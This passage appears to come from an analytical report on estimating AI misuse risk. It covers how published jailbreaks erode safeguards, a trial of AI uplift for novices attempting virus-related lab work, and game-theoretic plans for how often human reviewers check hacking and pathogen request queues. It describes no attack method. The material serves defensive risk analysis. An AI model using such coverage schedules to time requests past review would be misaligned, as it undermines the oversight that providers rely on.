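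Once somebody publishes a reusable jailbreak, the extra time E may shrink to the few minutes it takes to copy. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue after release, with testers who also search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks. In their simulation of a sudden collapse of the safeguards, which uses example figures, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level, so a developer that commits to fixing problems within one month would be in time. This argument doesn't work for harms that take only a few requests or a few days.

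They also warn that if every estimate in the chain is cautious, the result may be "crying wolf". For instance, if a developer doubles its estimates of the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success, the final risk estimate is eight times as high, and nobody looking at it could tell how much of it came from caution.

### Evidence about average attackers

A provider also needs to know how much harm a typical attacker could do with an answer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that model the laboratory work of producing a virus. About half could use the internet and leading AI models without safety filters, and the others could use only the internet.

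Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Those with AI did better at growing cells and got further on most of the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

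The result is a useful check on tests that involve no laboratory work. The AI Security Institute had found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. Writing the plan is evidently much easier than carrying it out. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

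But we can learn little about the most capable attackers from an average over novices. If one novice in 1,000 had the talent to succeed with AI, a group of 77 would have only a 7 per cent chance of including such a person. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, and the models their participants used are now more than a year old.

Assuming average rather than worst-case attackers can change which queue a maximin plan reviews most. Suppose a pathogen request causes the provider a loss of 10 only if the attacker can follow the instructions, and only one in 20 can. The average loss is then 0.5, and the expected losses from the two queues are equal when 4(1 − c) = 0.5c. The reviewer therefore checks hacking 89 per cent of the time, instead of 29 per cent for a worst-case attacker. The provider can use maximin without guessing attackers' goals, but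 it still has to account for their abilities when estimating its own losses.

### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis, which David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks proposed in 2009, is a middle option between trusting a single prediction and refusing to predict. The defender writes down what it believes about the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, including how unsure it is of each. The defender then works out what an attacker would do in every case, combines the answers into a probability for each possible attack, and picks the plan with the lowest expected loss. Unlike the fixed probabilities in ordinary risk analysis, these probabilities change with the defender's plan.

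Suppose the provider knows that an unreviewed hacking request is worth 6 to the attacker. Its best guess for a pathogen request is 2, but it could be much more. One way to express this is an exponential distribution with a mean of 2, which makes small values the most likely and still allows for very large ones. An attacker chooses pathogen work if its value is above 6(1 − c)/c, and under this distribution the probability of that is

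exp(−3(1 − c)/c).

| Plan | Hacking coverage | Chance of a pathogen request | Expected loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.75 | 37% | 3.39 | 7.5 |
| Adversarial risk analysis | 0.54 | 8% | 2.12 | 5.4 |
| Maximin | 0.29 (2/7) | less than 0.1% | 2.86 | 2.86 |

The equilibrium plan, which treats the best guess as certain, does worse than maximin here. The plan that accounts for the uncertainty does better than both, and it tolerates a fairly large error in the guess. If the true mean were 4 instead of 2, it would lose 2.83, still slightly less than maximin. But it would lose 5.4 to an attacker who wants only pathogen work.

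In this example the attacker sees the schedule and responds perfectly, so a Bayesian Stackelberg game with many attacker types would give the same answer as adversarial risk analysis. Unlike that game, adversarial risk analysis also lets the provider add a 20 per cent chance that the attacker ignores the schedule and picks a queue at random, which would move its best coverage from 0.54 to 0.52. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) explains that the method solves only the defender's problem and doesn't look for an equilibrium between the two sides. In a simple game where both sides move at once, a defender facing one attacker has to specify one probability distribution with this method and two with a Bayesian game.

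Adversarial risk analysis requires a great deal of modelling. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) notes that the defender has to work through the attacker's decision as well as its own, and that both typically grow exponentially as the problem gets larger. This isn't an obstacle with two queues, but getting the distributions is harder. For fraud, a provider could fit them to thousands of past cases. For pathogen requests, it would have to ask experts, and the best coverage would then depend heavily on how likely they thought the extreme values were, where they have the least evidence.
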